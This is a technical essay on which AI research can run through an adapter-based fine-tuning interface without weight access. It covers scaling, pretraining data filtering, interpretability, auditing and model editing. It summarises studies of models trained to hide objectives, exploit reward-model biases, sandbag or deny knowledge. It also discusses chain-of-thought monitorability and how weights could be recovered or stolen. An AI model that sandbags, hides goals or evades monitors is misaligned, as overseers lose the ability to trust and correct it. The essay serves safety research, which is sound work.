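With ten times the computation, the best model is about 3.0 times as large and trains on about 3.3 times as many tokens. Every point on a scaling curve is a new model trained from random weights, so a service that adds adapters to finished models can't produce any of them. But as in optimizer research, researchers can train the small models themselves. Only the largest runs, which test whether the curve continues, produce weights that a lab would want to protect. Even for those runs, most of the researchers need only the loss at each step, which the people running the job can send them.

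Studies that scale reinforcement learning are different because every run can start from the same finished model. A researcher might vary the number of problems, the number of attempts at each, the difficulty of the tasks or the size of the base model, and then plot the scores. Tinker's existing calls support all of this. The main danger is that the curve may flatten because the adapter has run out of capacity rather than because reinforcement learning has stopped helping. If so, scores would keep improving when part of the study is repeated at a higher rank.

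That check would miss LoRA's penalty for large batches, which doesn't depend on rank. Schulman measured the penalty in supervised learning, and it may be smaller in reinforcement learning. Still, a study of how reinforcement learning responds to larger batches should include some full-weight runs, because results from LoRA alone may reflect LoRA rather than reinforcement learning.

Scaling studies also need the same models to remain available. By June 2026, Thinking Machines had retired from Tinker both Qwen models used in *On-Policy Distillation*, and had to rewrite its published recipes for newer models. A lab could avoid this on its own server by keeping old models for as long as studies depend on them. It could also offer checkpoints from different points in pretraining as base models. Without seeing any weights, researchers could then measure how the benefit of reinforcement learning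 depends on the amount of prior pretraining.

Adapters can give misleading results in large supervised studies. Thinking Machines Lab found that Qwen3 8B's score on AIME 2024 rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training prompts. Full-weight training reached 60% at 400,000 prompts and, by extrapolation, would need about 2 million to reach 70%. A rank-32 adapter was well behind at 400,000, so a curve measured with it would be a poor guide to full-weight training at 2 million. An interface that trained all the weights would solve this problem without giving researchers the weights themselves.

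### Safety research that needs pretraining

Safety researchers also study pretraining, often to prevent a model from learning something. The clearest example is filtering, which removes dangerous texts from the data before training begins. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that this has to happen so early because models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and later methods have had trouble removing it.

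In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without texts related to biological threats. The filtered models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge and did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also resisted relearning that knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Safeguards added after pretraining failed after much less of this training. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, although it also removed many harmless documents.

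An adapter can't replace the filtered model in this experiment, so the people who build the safeguard need access to the weights. An adapter could make a finished model refuse questions about viruses, but the knowledge would still be in the base weights, and anyone who held those weights could remove the adapter. Once the filtered models are on a server, other researchers can try to restore the missing knowledge by training their own adapters, without holding the weights. On a model of about 8 billion parameters, a rank-128 adapter has about 350 million trained parameters, enough by Schulman's estimate to absorb all 300 million tokens.

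Results on filtering vary a lot. Casper and colleagues cite a test on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, where filtering was ineffective. Removing an entire scientific field seems to give more lasting protection than removing a niche topic or examples of a behaviour such as toxicity. Nobody knows whether larger models, which can learn more from each example, need stricter filters. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were too small to test this, with less than 1% as many parameters as Inkling. Casper and colleagues think the research most relevant to risk will test realistic changes to the data of frontier models. Such tests are slow and expensive, because a team may discover only at the end of a long run that its filter failed.

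In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems. Adding documents about bad behaviour made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while adding documents about good behaviour cut the rate of misaligned actions from 45% to 9%. Some of the effect survived later training. Researchers can run a related experiment through an adapter-based interface by training an adapter on similar documents after pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues ran a smaller-scale experiment of this kind, but trained full models instead of adapters. Such experiments can show whether these documents change a finished model, but not how much of its original behaviour came from text about AI in its pretraining data.

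A third line of research concerns whether better pretraining makes models harder to monitor. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of misbehaviour. This monitoring is less useful if a model can solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced tests of how well the monitoring works and examined how reinforcement learning and the scale of pretraining affect it.

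OpenAI researchers returned to the subject in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), which measures how much a model can do without visible reasoning and how well it can control what its visible reasoning contains. Models could do more without visible reasoning if their base versions were better at predicting text, and some changes to the architecture also increased this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as labs scale them up.

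*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, LessWrong, 2026) collects evidence that a base model's perplexity is strongly correlated, across models, with its ability to answer without visible reasoning. It calls on all frontier labs to publish this relationship for their own models. An interface could support both measurements. A program can calculate perplexity from the logprobs of a fixed set of documents, and measure ability without visible reasoning by asking for an immediate answer. If a lab put its older base models on the server, any of its researchers could check the correlation without access to the weights.

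Finding the cause of the correlation is harder, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer and to have different architectures, and any of these could explain part of it. To separate these factors, researchers have to pretrain models that differ in only one respect. Small models can show which changes matter at small scale, but they may fail the hardest problems with or without visible reasoning. In that case, they provide little evidence about when monitoring will stop working on a frontier model.

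### When a pretraining run becomes a protected model

As Redwood Research expected, small models and the early part of a large run are enough for most pretraining research, including comparing filters, testing data mixtures and fitting scaling curves. But a large run goes from harmless to dangerous as it proceeds, so a lab has to decide when to restrict access to it.

Redwood also suggested, less convincingly, that pretrained models might not be very dangerous if most of a model's capability came from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can add very little information compared with pretraining, and a thief may be able to replace what it adds. In figures quoted by Thinking Machines Lab, the Qwen team used 17,920 hours of processor time to raise a model's AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6% with reinforcement learning. On-policy distillation from a stronger model raised it to 74.4%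 in 1,800 hours. That was a small model and a narrow skill, and a thief would find it much harder to reproduce months of training on complex tasks. Even so, a lab should judge a pretrained checkpoint by what it can do after some further training, rather than by how it behaves before that training.

Loss is a useful early warning of a model's growing capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining and that later methods mainly harness it. Pachocki (2026) proposes perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers' models and informing shared safety standards. A lab could use the same measure within a single training run by testing each checkpoint on a fixed set of private documents and restricting access before the loss fell to that of the best publicly downloadable model.

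A new model could catch up with the best open model early in its training run. Suppose the run uses ten times as much computation as the open model's did, with an equally good recipe. After a tenth of the run, the two models will have had the same amount of computation. The new one will probably still be somewhat worse, because it is too large for that amount of training and its learning rate is still high. But it is likely to catch up well before the halfway point, and sooner with a better recipe.

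The high learning rate can also make a checkpoint look safer than it is. Lowering the rate for a short final period usually reduces the loss, and a thief could do this with a stolen copy. Tan and colleagues did the same to measure their adapters at several points in one run, copying the run each time and lowering the copy's learning rate to zero. A lab that wants to know how capable a checkpoint could become should lower the learning rate on a copy, fine-tune it and then test it, leaving a margin because a thief might get better results.

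Once the run passes the threshold, the operator can still publish the loss curve inside the lab and offer selected checkpoints through the interface, where researchers can sample from them, measure their logprobs and train adapters on them. The team maintaining the run needs more access. A sudden rise in the loss may come from bad data, a faulty processor or growing activations, and the team may have to examine the weights and gradients to find out which.

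## Interpretability that reads activations and weights

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internals. Some methods use activations, some need gradients, and only a few work on the weight matrices themselves, though Redwood Research expected interpretability to be the main kind of research that needs the best models' weights.

The usual labels for access don't separate these cases well. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into black-box (queries and outputs only), grey-box (a limited view of the internals, such as logprobs or some activations) and white-box (activations, gradients and fine-tuning). Tinker offers fine-tuning, which they count as white-box, but not the activations that even grey-box access can include. To find out whether a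 method can run through such an interface, a researcher has to check that the interface has a call for every step.

### Methods that read or change activations

Most of these methods work on the residual stream. Write $h$ for its list of numbers for one token at one layer.

To train a probe, a researcher collects texts with a known label, such as honest and dishonest answers, runs the model on them and records $h$ at a chosen layer. The researcher then fits a list of numbers $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

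$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

is close to 1 for dishonest answers and close to 0 for honest ones. If $h$ has 8,192 numbers, the probe has only 8,193 parameters. The first call that Tinker lacks is a forward pass that returns $h$. Training an adapter to label the answers is not a full substitute, because the training may teach the model a distinction that it didn't previously make.

Steering changes $h$ while the model runs. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty. They recorded the activations at the last token of honest and dishonest responses, subtracted the dishonest activations from the honest ones, and added the difference at every token of new conversations. They did this at layer 40, halfway through the model. Steering needs the same missing call as a probe, plus a version of `sample` that accepts a vector and a layer number.

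Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are for researchers who don't know in advance what to look for. An SAE is a small network that rewrites $h$ as a combination of a few features from a very large set:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

Training makes $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is active and name it, for example "criticism of regulation". The interface again lacks the call that returns $h$, which is needed here for a very large number of tokens. The output can also be too long to read. If 50 features are active at each token, a 500-token answer produces 25,000 feature activations. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability work, describes an SAE trained on the average of $h$ over a whole turn of conversation, which would reduce the 25,000 to 50.

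Other methods turn activations into words. The logit lens multiplies $h$ from a middle layer by the model's output matrix, which normally converts the last layer's activations into scores for the next token. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) applied it to a model they had trained to act on the user's gender while denying that it knew the gender. In some examples, words for the right gender were prominent in the middle layers during the denial. The logit lens needs the output matrix as well as activations, but a server could do the multiplication and return only the top words. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate activations into readable text with a method called natural language autoencoders.

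### Methods that need gradients

Gradient attribution measures how strongly each part of an input affects the output. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, used it on models that answer yes or no to a description with ten fields, such as a car's year, colour and horsepower. They took the difference $\Delta$ between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" and worked backwards from it to the numbers $e_t$ that represent each input token. A field's importance is the total size of the gradients at its tokens:

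$$s_f = \sum_{t \in f} \left\lVert \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial e_t} \right\rVert$$

The first missing call is a backward pass that returns these gradients. Tinker's server already does most of the computation, because `forward_backward` has to propagate gradients back through the later layers to update the adapters in the early ones, but it doesn't return those gradients to the user. A user can get a rough substitute by changing one field at a time and comparing the logprobs of "yes" and "no", but this takes an extra query for each field.

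Influence functions trace a behaviour back to training data. They estimate how the loss on a test example $q$ would change if a training example $z$ had counted for slightly more:

$$I(z,q) = -\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

$H$ holds the second derivatives of the training loss, and researchers have to approximate it. A negative value means that more weight on $z$ would lower the loss on $q$. The gradients cover every weight in the model, so for Inkling each would have 975 billion entries. Tinker has no call that computes gradients for the base weights. But the result for each training example is a single number, so a server could do the calculation and return only that number.

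### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing looks for the steps that lead from a prompt to an answer. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, developed the method on an 18-layer model, and a companion paper applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but imitates the feed-forward layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the feed-forward outputs of that layer and later ones. For a given prompt, the researchers replace the feed-forward layers with the transcoder and fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. Each feature's direct effect on later features is then linear, so a backward pass can calculate it. The researchers prune the resulting graph of features, then check it by suppressing features in the original model.

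Circuit tracing first needs a call that returns activations, which adapter-based interfaces lack. The activations it needs are the inputs and outputs of the feed-forward layers throughout the model. It then needs a backward pass with parts of the computation frozen. This pass uses the weights, but the researcher never has to see them. A lab could therefore support circuit tracing by running the code itself, although that code would be much more complicated than for a probe.

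The method takes attention patterns as given, so it doesn't fully explain why a model attends to one token and not another. This is one reason some researchers want to study the weights directly.

### Splitting weight matrices into parts

A weight matrix has no obvious division into working parts. Parameter decomposition tries to find one. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each matrix as a sum of subcomponents, each of which is a column times a row:

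$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^{\top}$$

The row $v_c$ determines which inputs the subcomponent responds to, and the column $u_c$ determines what it adds to the output. An adapter has the same form, but it is added to $W$, whereas a decomposition has to account for $W$ itself. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, because models often represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions.

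Countless sums add up to the same matrix. The method searches for one in which the model uses only a few subcomponents on any given input. A training step works like this:

1. Run the original model on an input and record its output.
2. For each subcomponent, use a tiny network to predict its importance $g_c$ on this input, from 0 to 1. The tiny network's only input is $v_c^{\top}a$, where $a$ is the list of activations entering the matrix.
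3. Multiply each subcomponent by a random number between $g_c$ and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays whole, and one with importance 0 may keep any fraction of its strength.
4. Rebuild the matrices from these masked subcomponents, run the model again and compare the output with the original.
5. Adjust the subcomponents and the tiny networks to reduce the difference in output, the total predicted importance, and the squared difference between $W$ and the full sum.

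If a random mask weakens a supposedly unimportant subcomponent and the output changes, the loss goes up, and training raises that subcomponent's predicted importance. The interface has no call that returns $W$, which the last step compares with the sum. It also has no way to run the model with user-supplied matrices, which the fourth step requires.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method only on toy networks whose correct decomposition they knew. The smallest network compresses five input features into two numbers and then reconstructs them, using a single matrix with ten entries. Each column of the matrix matters only when its feature is present, so the correct decomposition has one subcomponent per column. Of the 20 available subcomponents, five matched the columns almost exactly after training, and the other 15 shrank to nearly nothing. An earlier method, attribution-based parameter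 decomposition, had produced parts about 10% too small.

Another toy network uses 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions. The method split its input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one for each function, even though the matrix has only 50 rows. It split the output matrix into 50 subcomponents that always act together. The earlier method had divided the output matrix into about 100 parts, which the team thinks was an error caused by a badly chosen setting. The new method is also sensitive to its settings. When the penalty on importance was too small, one function was spread across several subcomponents, and when it was too large, the output matrix was split into too many pieces. The largest network in the paper had 51 neurons in three layers, with about 100,000 weights to decompose.

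*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The main change was to add adversarial masks to the random ones. During training, the method searches for the combination of masks that damages the output most, among those the predicted importances allow.

Testing combinations matters because it exposes decompositions that are only lookup tables. A decomposition could have a separate part for every training text, where each part reproduces the model's output on its own text and counts as unimportant on all the others. It would look perfect if researchers only switched off all the unimportant parts together, but it would reveal nothing about how the model works. It fails once the test allows any mixture of the unimportant parts to stay on, because they interfere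 with one another.

The team split 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 of which were still in use after training. The model needed an average of 205 at each token. Many had a recognizable role. For example, a pair in the second layer's attention detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Subcomponents in the attention layers often spread across several heads, which earlier methods had trouble untangling. The team also changed the model's predictions of emoticons by editing one subcomponent by hand.

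The decomposition is still quite rough. The original model has a loss of 2.71. With every subcomponent switched on, the loss is 2.72, but with only those rated important, it is 2.94, which the original model had reached after 12% of its training. Masks found in 20 steps of adversarial search did moderate damage, while those found in 160 steps completely changed the output. The method needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same loss when each used its standard training, but this advantage disappeared when the team trained all the methods on the same objectives.

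Decomposition is awkward for a server-side job because good subcomponents add up to the original weights, so anyone who downloads them all has the model's matrices. The loss of 2.72 shows how little is missing. A server could keep the subcomponents and return only their labels, the texts on which they matter and the connections between them. It could also decompose only the mechanisms that the model uses on a narrow set of texts, which Bushnaq and colleagues suggest as a way to save computation. They also suggest decomposing only the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. For an adapter, that change is $BA$, which the user may already have, but the user would still need the server to run the model with parts of the adapter switched off at particular tokens.

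Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, worked with much larger models by decomposing one matrix at a time. They took a single matrix from each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B. Their method records the activations $x$ that enter the matrix and the activations $y = Wx$ that leave it, then trains the subcomponents to reproduce $y$ from $x$, without comparing outputs at the end of the model. An SAE-like encoder, trained at the same time, determines which subcomponents are active at each token.

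In a test on a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, a language model had to pick the odd one out of five text examples. It succeeded 62% of the time with the new method's subcomponents and 20% of the time, no better than chance, with those of the 2026 adversarial method. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the adversarial method, because its developers had demonstrated it only on a small model and by decomposing all the layers together. Cao and colleagues also dropped the requirements that the subcomponents add up to $W$ and that any unimportant combination can be removed, after finding that these requirements had mixed or negative effects. Without them, it is less certain that the subcomponents are parts the model actually uses. In their framework, a transcoder is a special case of the new method.

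The weights can be recovered from $x$ and $y$, even though this approach doesn't use them directly. The Qwen matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so 4,096 tokens with linearly independent inputs are enough, in exact arithmetic, to solve for all 16.8 million entries. Cao and colleagues trained on 2 billion tokens. Rounding would make the solution less exact, but a lab should treat anyone with bulk access to a matrix's inputs and outputs as having the matrix itself.

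### Models built to be readable

OpenAI researchers have tried to avoid the difficulty by training models whose weights are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. After every AdamW step, they kept the largest entries of each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer entries as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

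They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without losing the ability. The circuits that remained had about a sixteenth as many connections as those left in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects that a token contains an opening quote, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head later finds the quote and copies its type to the end of the string.

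Gao and colleagues also used the circuits to predict mistakes. One model decides how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realized that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that researchers can learn something about ordinary models by studying readable ones.

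*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that an automated process found readable explanations for up to 20–30% of the individual nonzero weights with a large effect on the loss, compared with 0–3% in ordinary models.

An adapter can't make a finished model sparse, so this research has to start from random weights and use a modified optimizer, but it doesn't need a protected model. Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect such models ever to reach the frontier.

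They do hope to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an ordinary four-layer model and back. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quote type and sent the change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other quotation mark. To do this with a protected model, researchers would have to read and replace its activations before every attention and feed-forward layer, and pass gradients back through it.

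### Whether a few layers of activations are enough

Some interpretability researchers believe most current work on frontier models needs only the residual stream, at a few layers or even one. If so, a lab could support most of the field by offering calls that read $h$ and add a vector to it.

| Method | What it reads or changes | Are a few layers enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, SAEs, logit lens | Reads activations | Yes |
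| Steering | Reads and changes activations | Yes |
| Gradient attribution | Reads gradients at the input | No, it needs a backward pass |
| Influence functions | Uses gradients for all the weights | No |
| Circuit tracing | Reads activations throughout the model, then runs a special backward pass | No |
| Stochastic and adversarial decomposition | Reads and replaces weight matrices | No |
| Cao and colleagues' decomposition | Reads both sides of a matrix | Yes, but this reveals the matrix |
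| Bridges to a sparse model | Reads and replaces activations throughout the model | No |

Most interpretability work on large models uses the methods in the first two rows, although the claim looks weak when counted by method. All five white-box tools in *AuditBench* use layer 40 or layer 50. Anthropic's probes and steering on Claude Fable 5 belong in the same rows. To study Kimi K2 Thinking, which runs across eight processors, engineers at the interpretability company Goodfire captured the residual stream just after each feed-forward layer adds to it. Capturing it there meant they didn't have to assemble the activations from pieces on different processors, according to Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale*.

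Research priorities have also moved in this direction. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described the team's shift towards testable tasks connected with safety problems in today's models. This shift favours methods that already work on full-size models.

Circuit tracing is the clearest exception, since researchers have applied it to a production model. Parameter decomposition isn't an exception yet, because nobody has decomposed a whole frontier model. Inkling has about 14,500 times as many parameters as the largest model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. So the claim is roughly right about current practice, but partly because the weight-level methods are immature. It could become wrong if they improve. The claim also describes finished methods better than the search for them, because someone has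 to compare many layers before settling on layer 40.

### What auditors lose without internals

A lab that offered none of these calls would rule out any discovery that depends on them. Charnock and colleagues argue that access to a model's internals makes evaluations more rigorous and helps evaluators find dangerous abilities that querying the model does not reveal. Researchers can test this by planting a secret in a model and giving investigators different tools to find it.

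Marks and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit known biases in the automated system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to find the model's objective, and three succeeded. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on having samples of the training data. The team that failed had neither the data nor the weights, so the result can't show how much access to the internals contributed. A lab could give auditors the training data without the weights.

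Sheshadri and colleagues compared sets of tools more systematically. They used adapters to train 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt. It identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone.

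The best tools only queried the model. One gave it raw text to continue without the usual chat format, one had it write the user's next message, and one supplied the opening words of its answer. These techniques were no better than chat when the investigator used them directly, but success rates rose to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% when a second AI model generated many varied prompts for them. All three tools fit Tinker's `sample` call, because the user's program controls every token of the prompt.

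White-box tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made the investigator slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confession. Steering towards honesty lowered success overall, to 22.3%, partly because the steered models admitted to faults they didn't have.

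Even when the internals contained a clue, the investigator often missed it. For example, in a model that cheats on programming tests, SAE features pointed to competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked generic coding questions. A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even in 2025, might use such clues better. However, white-box tools did worse even though planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find in activations, since narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's representations.

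Cywiński and colleagues had found the same ranking a few months earlier on models that keep a secret. Supplying the start of an answer worked best. The logit lens and SAEs also helped consistently, but not as much.

A model's own words are useful only if they are true, so Zhong and colleagues varied whether models explained themselves truthfully. They trained 720 small models with adapters to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, which used one to four of the ten input fields. Some models learned to explain the rule correctly, some to explain it falsely, and some not to explain it at all. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions. The table gives the investigator's accuracy in percent, with margins of about 2 points.

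| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

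Asking the model was the best method when it told the truth, but slightly worse than using no method when it lied. Only the gradient methods helped in all three cases. Their scores depended on whether a field mattered to the decision, whereas the logit lens's scores, for example, depended mostly on which field it was. These results count against the claim about a few layers of activations, because a backward pass was the only kind of internal access that reliably helped.

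But the test may exaggerate what an interface user would lose. The investigator couldn't choose its ten examples, while a user of Tinker could change one field at a time and watch the logprobs. Relevance patching beat having no tool by about 10 points with three examples, and by less as the number of examples grew.

Fine-tuning can also be an auditing tool, and an adapter-based interface provides it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team led by the UK AI Security Institute looked for models that deliberately underperform on tests. Querying the models did not expose those that had learned to imitate a weaker model. Probes did better, but they gave false alarms on harmless quirks, such as a habit of using double negatives. Training a model on a single correct answer to a test question worked best, and restored the full performance of every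 sandbagging model. It also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement was not proof of sandbagging.

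## Pruning, editing and quantizing trained weights

Pruning, editing and quantization all change a model's weights after training. Pruning sets some weights to zero, editing changes a single fact the model has learned, and quantization stores every weight in fewer bits. An adapter-based training interface supports none of these directly, because the usual methods start by reading the weight matrix they will change.

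### What the three methods calculate

Researchers can prune, edit or quantize a weight matrix $W$ by direct calculation, without further training. Besides $W$, they need a summary of the inputs it usually receives. They run the model on sample text, collect the input vectors that reach $W$ as the columns of a matrix $X$, and compute $XX^{\top}$, which contains the inputs' second moments. Each diagonal entry measures how strong one input coordinate is across the sample, and each of the other entries measures how much two coordinates rise and fall together.

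They show how much damage a change would do. If researchers add $\Delta$ to $W$, the outputs change by $\Delta X$, and the squares of those changes add up to

$$\lVert \Delta X \rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}\left(\Delta\, XX^{\top} \Delta^{\top}\right)$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. All three methods force one part of the matrix's behaviour to change, then choose the rest of $\Delta$ to keep this sum small.

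For editing, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME, short for rank-one model editing. It treats a feed-forward matrix as a memory that takes a key and returns a value. The key $k_*$ is the input that represents a subject, such as the Space Needle. The value $v_*$ is an output that would make the model give a new answer, such as Paris. ROME makes the matrix return $v_*$ for $k_*$:

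$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}, \qquad C = KK^{\top}$$

$K$ holds the inputs to the matrix on a sample of Wikipedia text, so $C$ is $XX^{\top}$ under another name.

For pruning, Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, set a weight $w_m$ to zero and adjust the other weights in its row to compensate:

$$\delta = -\frac{w_m}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}\,H^{-1}_{:,m}, \qquad H = XX^{\top}$$

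For quantization, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, round a weight $w_q$ to the nearest permitted value and compensate in the same way:

$$\delta = -\frac{w_q - \mathrm{quant}(w_q)}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}_{:,q}, \qquad H = 2XX^{\top}$$

The factor of 2 cancels, so pruning is the special case in which every chosen weight rounds to zero. Rounding all of column $q$ at once is the same as a ROME edit whose key is 1 in position $q$ and 0 elsewhere, and whose value is the rounded column.

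Both compression methods work through the columns from left to right and adjust only the weights further to the right to compensate. This order lets all the rows share one series of inverse matrices, which makes the methods fast enough for very large models. Each took about four hours on a single processor to compress a model with about 175 billion parameters.

A matrix with four weights shows the difference between the results:

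$$W = \begin{pmatrix}4.4 & 1.4\\ 1.2 & 3.2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad XX^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

The two inputs tend to rise together. If the first weight in a row falls by 1, the best repair is therefore to raise the second by 0.5. Suppose that researchers want to edit the output for the input $(1, 0)$ from $(4.4, 1.2)$ to $(5.4, 3.2)$, or to prune half of the weights, or to round all of them to whole numbers. The three changes are

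$$\Delta_{\text{edit}} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.5\\ 2 & -1\end{pmatrix}, \quad \Delta_{\text{prune}} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & -1.4\\ -1.2 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}, \quad \Delta_{\text{round}} = \begin{pmatrix}-0.4 & 0.6\\ -0.2 & -0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

Pruning removes the 1.4 and the 1.2, and raises the 3.2 to 3.8 to make up for the loss of the 1.2. In the rounded matrix, rounding the 4.4 to 4 raises its neighbour from 1.4 to 1.6, so the neighbour rounds to 2 instead of 1. Although 2 is further from the original 1.4, using it reduces the squared change in that row's outputs from 0.96 to 0.56.

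### Whether an adapter could hold the change

The rank of a change is the smallest number of column-times-row products that add up to it. In the edit above, the second row is twice the first, so the rank is one. An adapter with $B = (1, 2)^{\top}$, $A = (1, -0.5)$ and a scaling factor of 1 would represent it exactly. Every ROME edit has rank one, whatever the size of the matrix, so a rank-one adapter can represent it exactly. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) also writes the change as a column vector times a row vector.

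MEMIT, a successor to ROME, inserts many facts at once, and its update to each matrix it changes can have a rank as high as the number of facts. A few dozen edits would fit within Tinker's maximum rank of 128, but 2,000 might not.

The other two changes have rank two, the highest possible for a matrix of this size. Rounding a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix will normally produce a change of rank 4,096, because no column of rounding errors is a combination of the others. A small adapter can only approximate that change. If the rounding errors behave like independent random numbers, the best rank-128 approximation captures about 11% of their total squared size.

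Even an adapter that reproduced the change exactly would not compress the model. The server would still store the original matrix and multiply by it, and the adapter would add more parameters, so it would save neither memory nor time. A 175-billion-parameter model in 16-bit numbers needs at least five processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. GPTQ made such a model fit on one and generate text about 3.25 times as fast on high-end processors. SparseGPT pruned more than 100 billion weights from a model of the same size.

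A ROME edit would fit in an adapter, but a Tinker user couldn't compute it. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on a factual prompt normally, then with noise added to the subject's name, then with the noise but with one clean activation put back. The activations that restore the right answer show where the model recalls the fact. In the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, feed-forward layers in the middle of the model mattered most, at the last token of the subject's name.
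2. Put about 50 short random texts before the subject's name, record the activations that enter the chosen matrix, and average them to get $k_*$.
3. Use gradients to search for a $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing its other ideas about what the subject is.
4. Compute $C$ and apply the formula.

The first three steps read or replace activations, and the fourth needs both activations and $W$. A researcher who obtained the edit elsewhere would have no documented way to install it. Tinker's `load_state` call loads a checkpoint from the address where it is already saved on the server, and the reference page for the training calls lists no call that uploads an adapter.

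Users can instead train an adapter on examples of the new fact. How much they lose by doing so depends on how well the specialized methods work.

### Whether edits hold in realistic use

Editing methods usually score close to 100% in the studies that introduce them. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that these scores depend heavily on how researchers test the edited model. The usual test supplies the correct preceding tokens each time the model predicts the next token of the answer, so an early mistake can't affect later predictions. It also cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides any errors the model would have added after that point.

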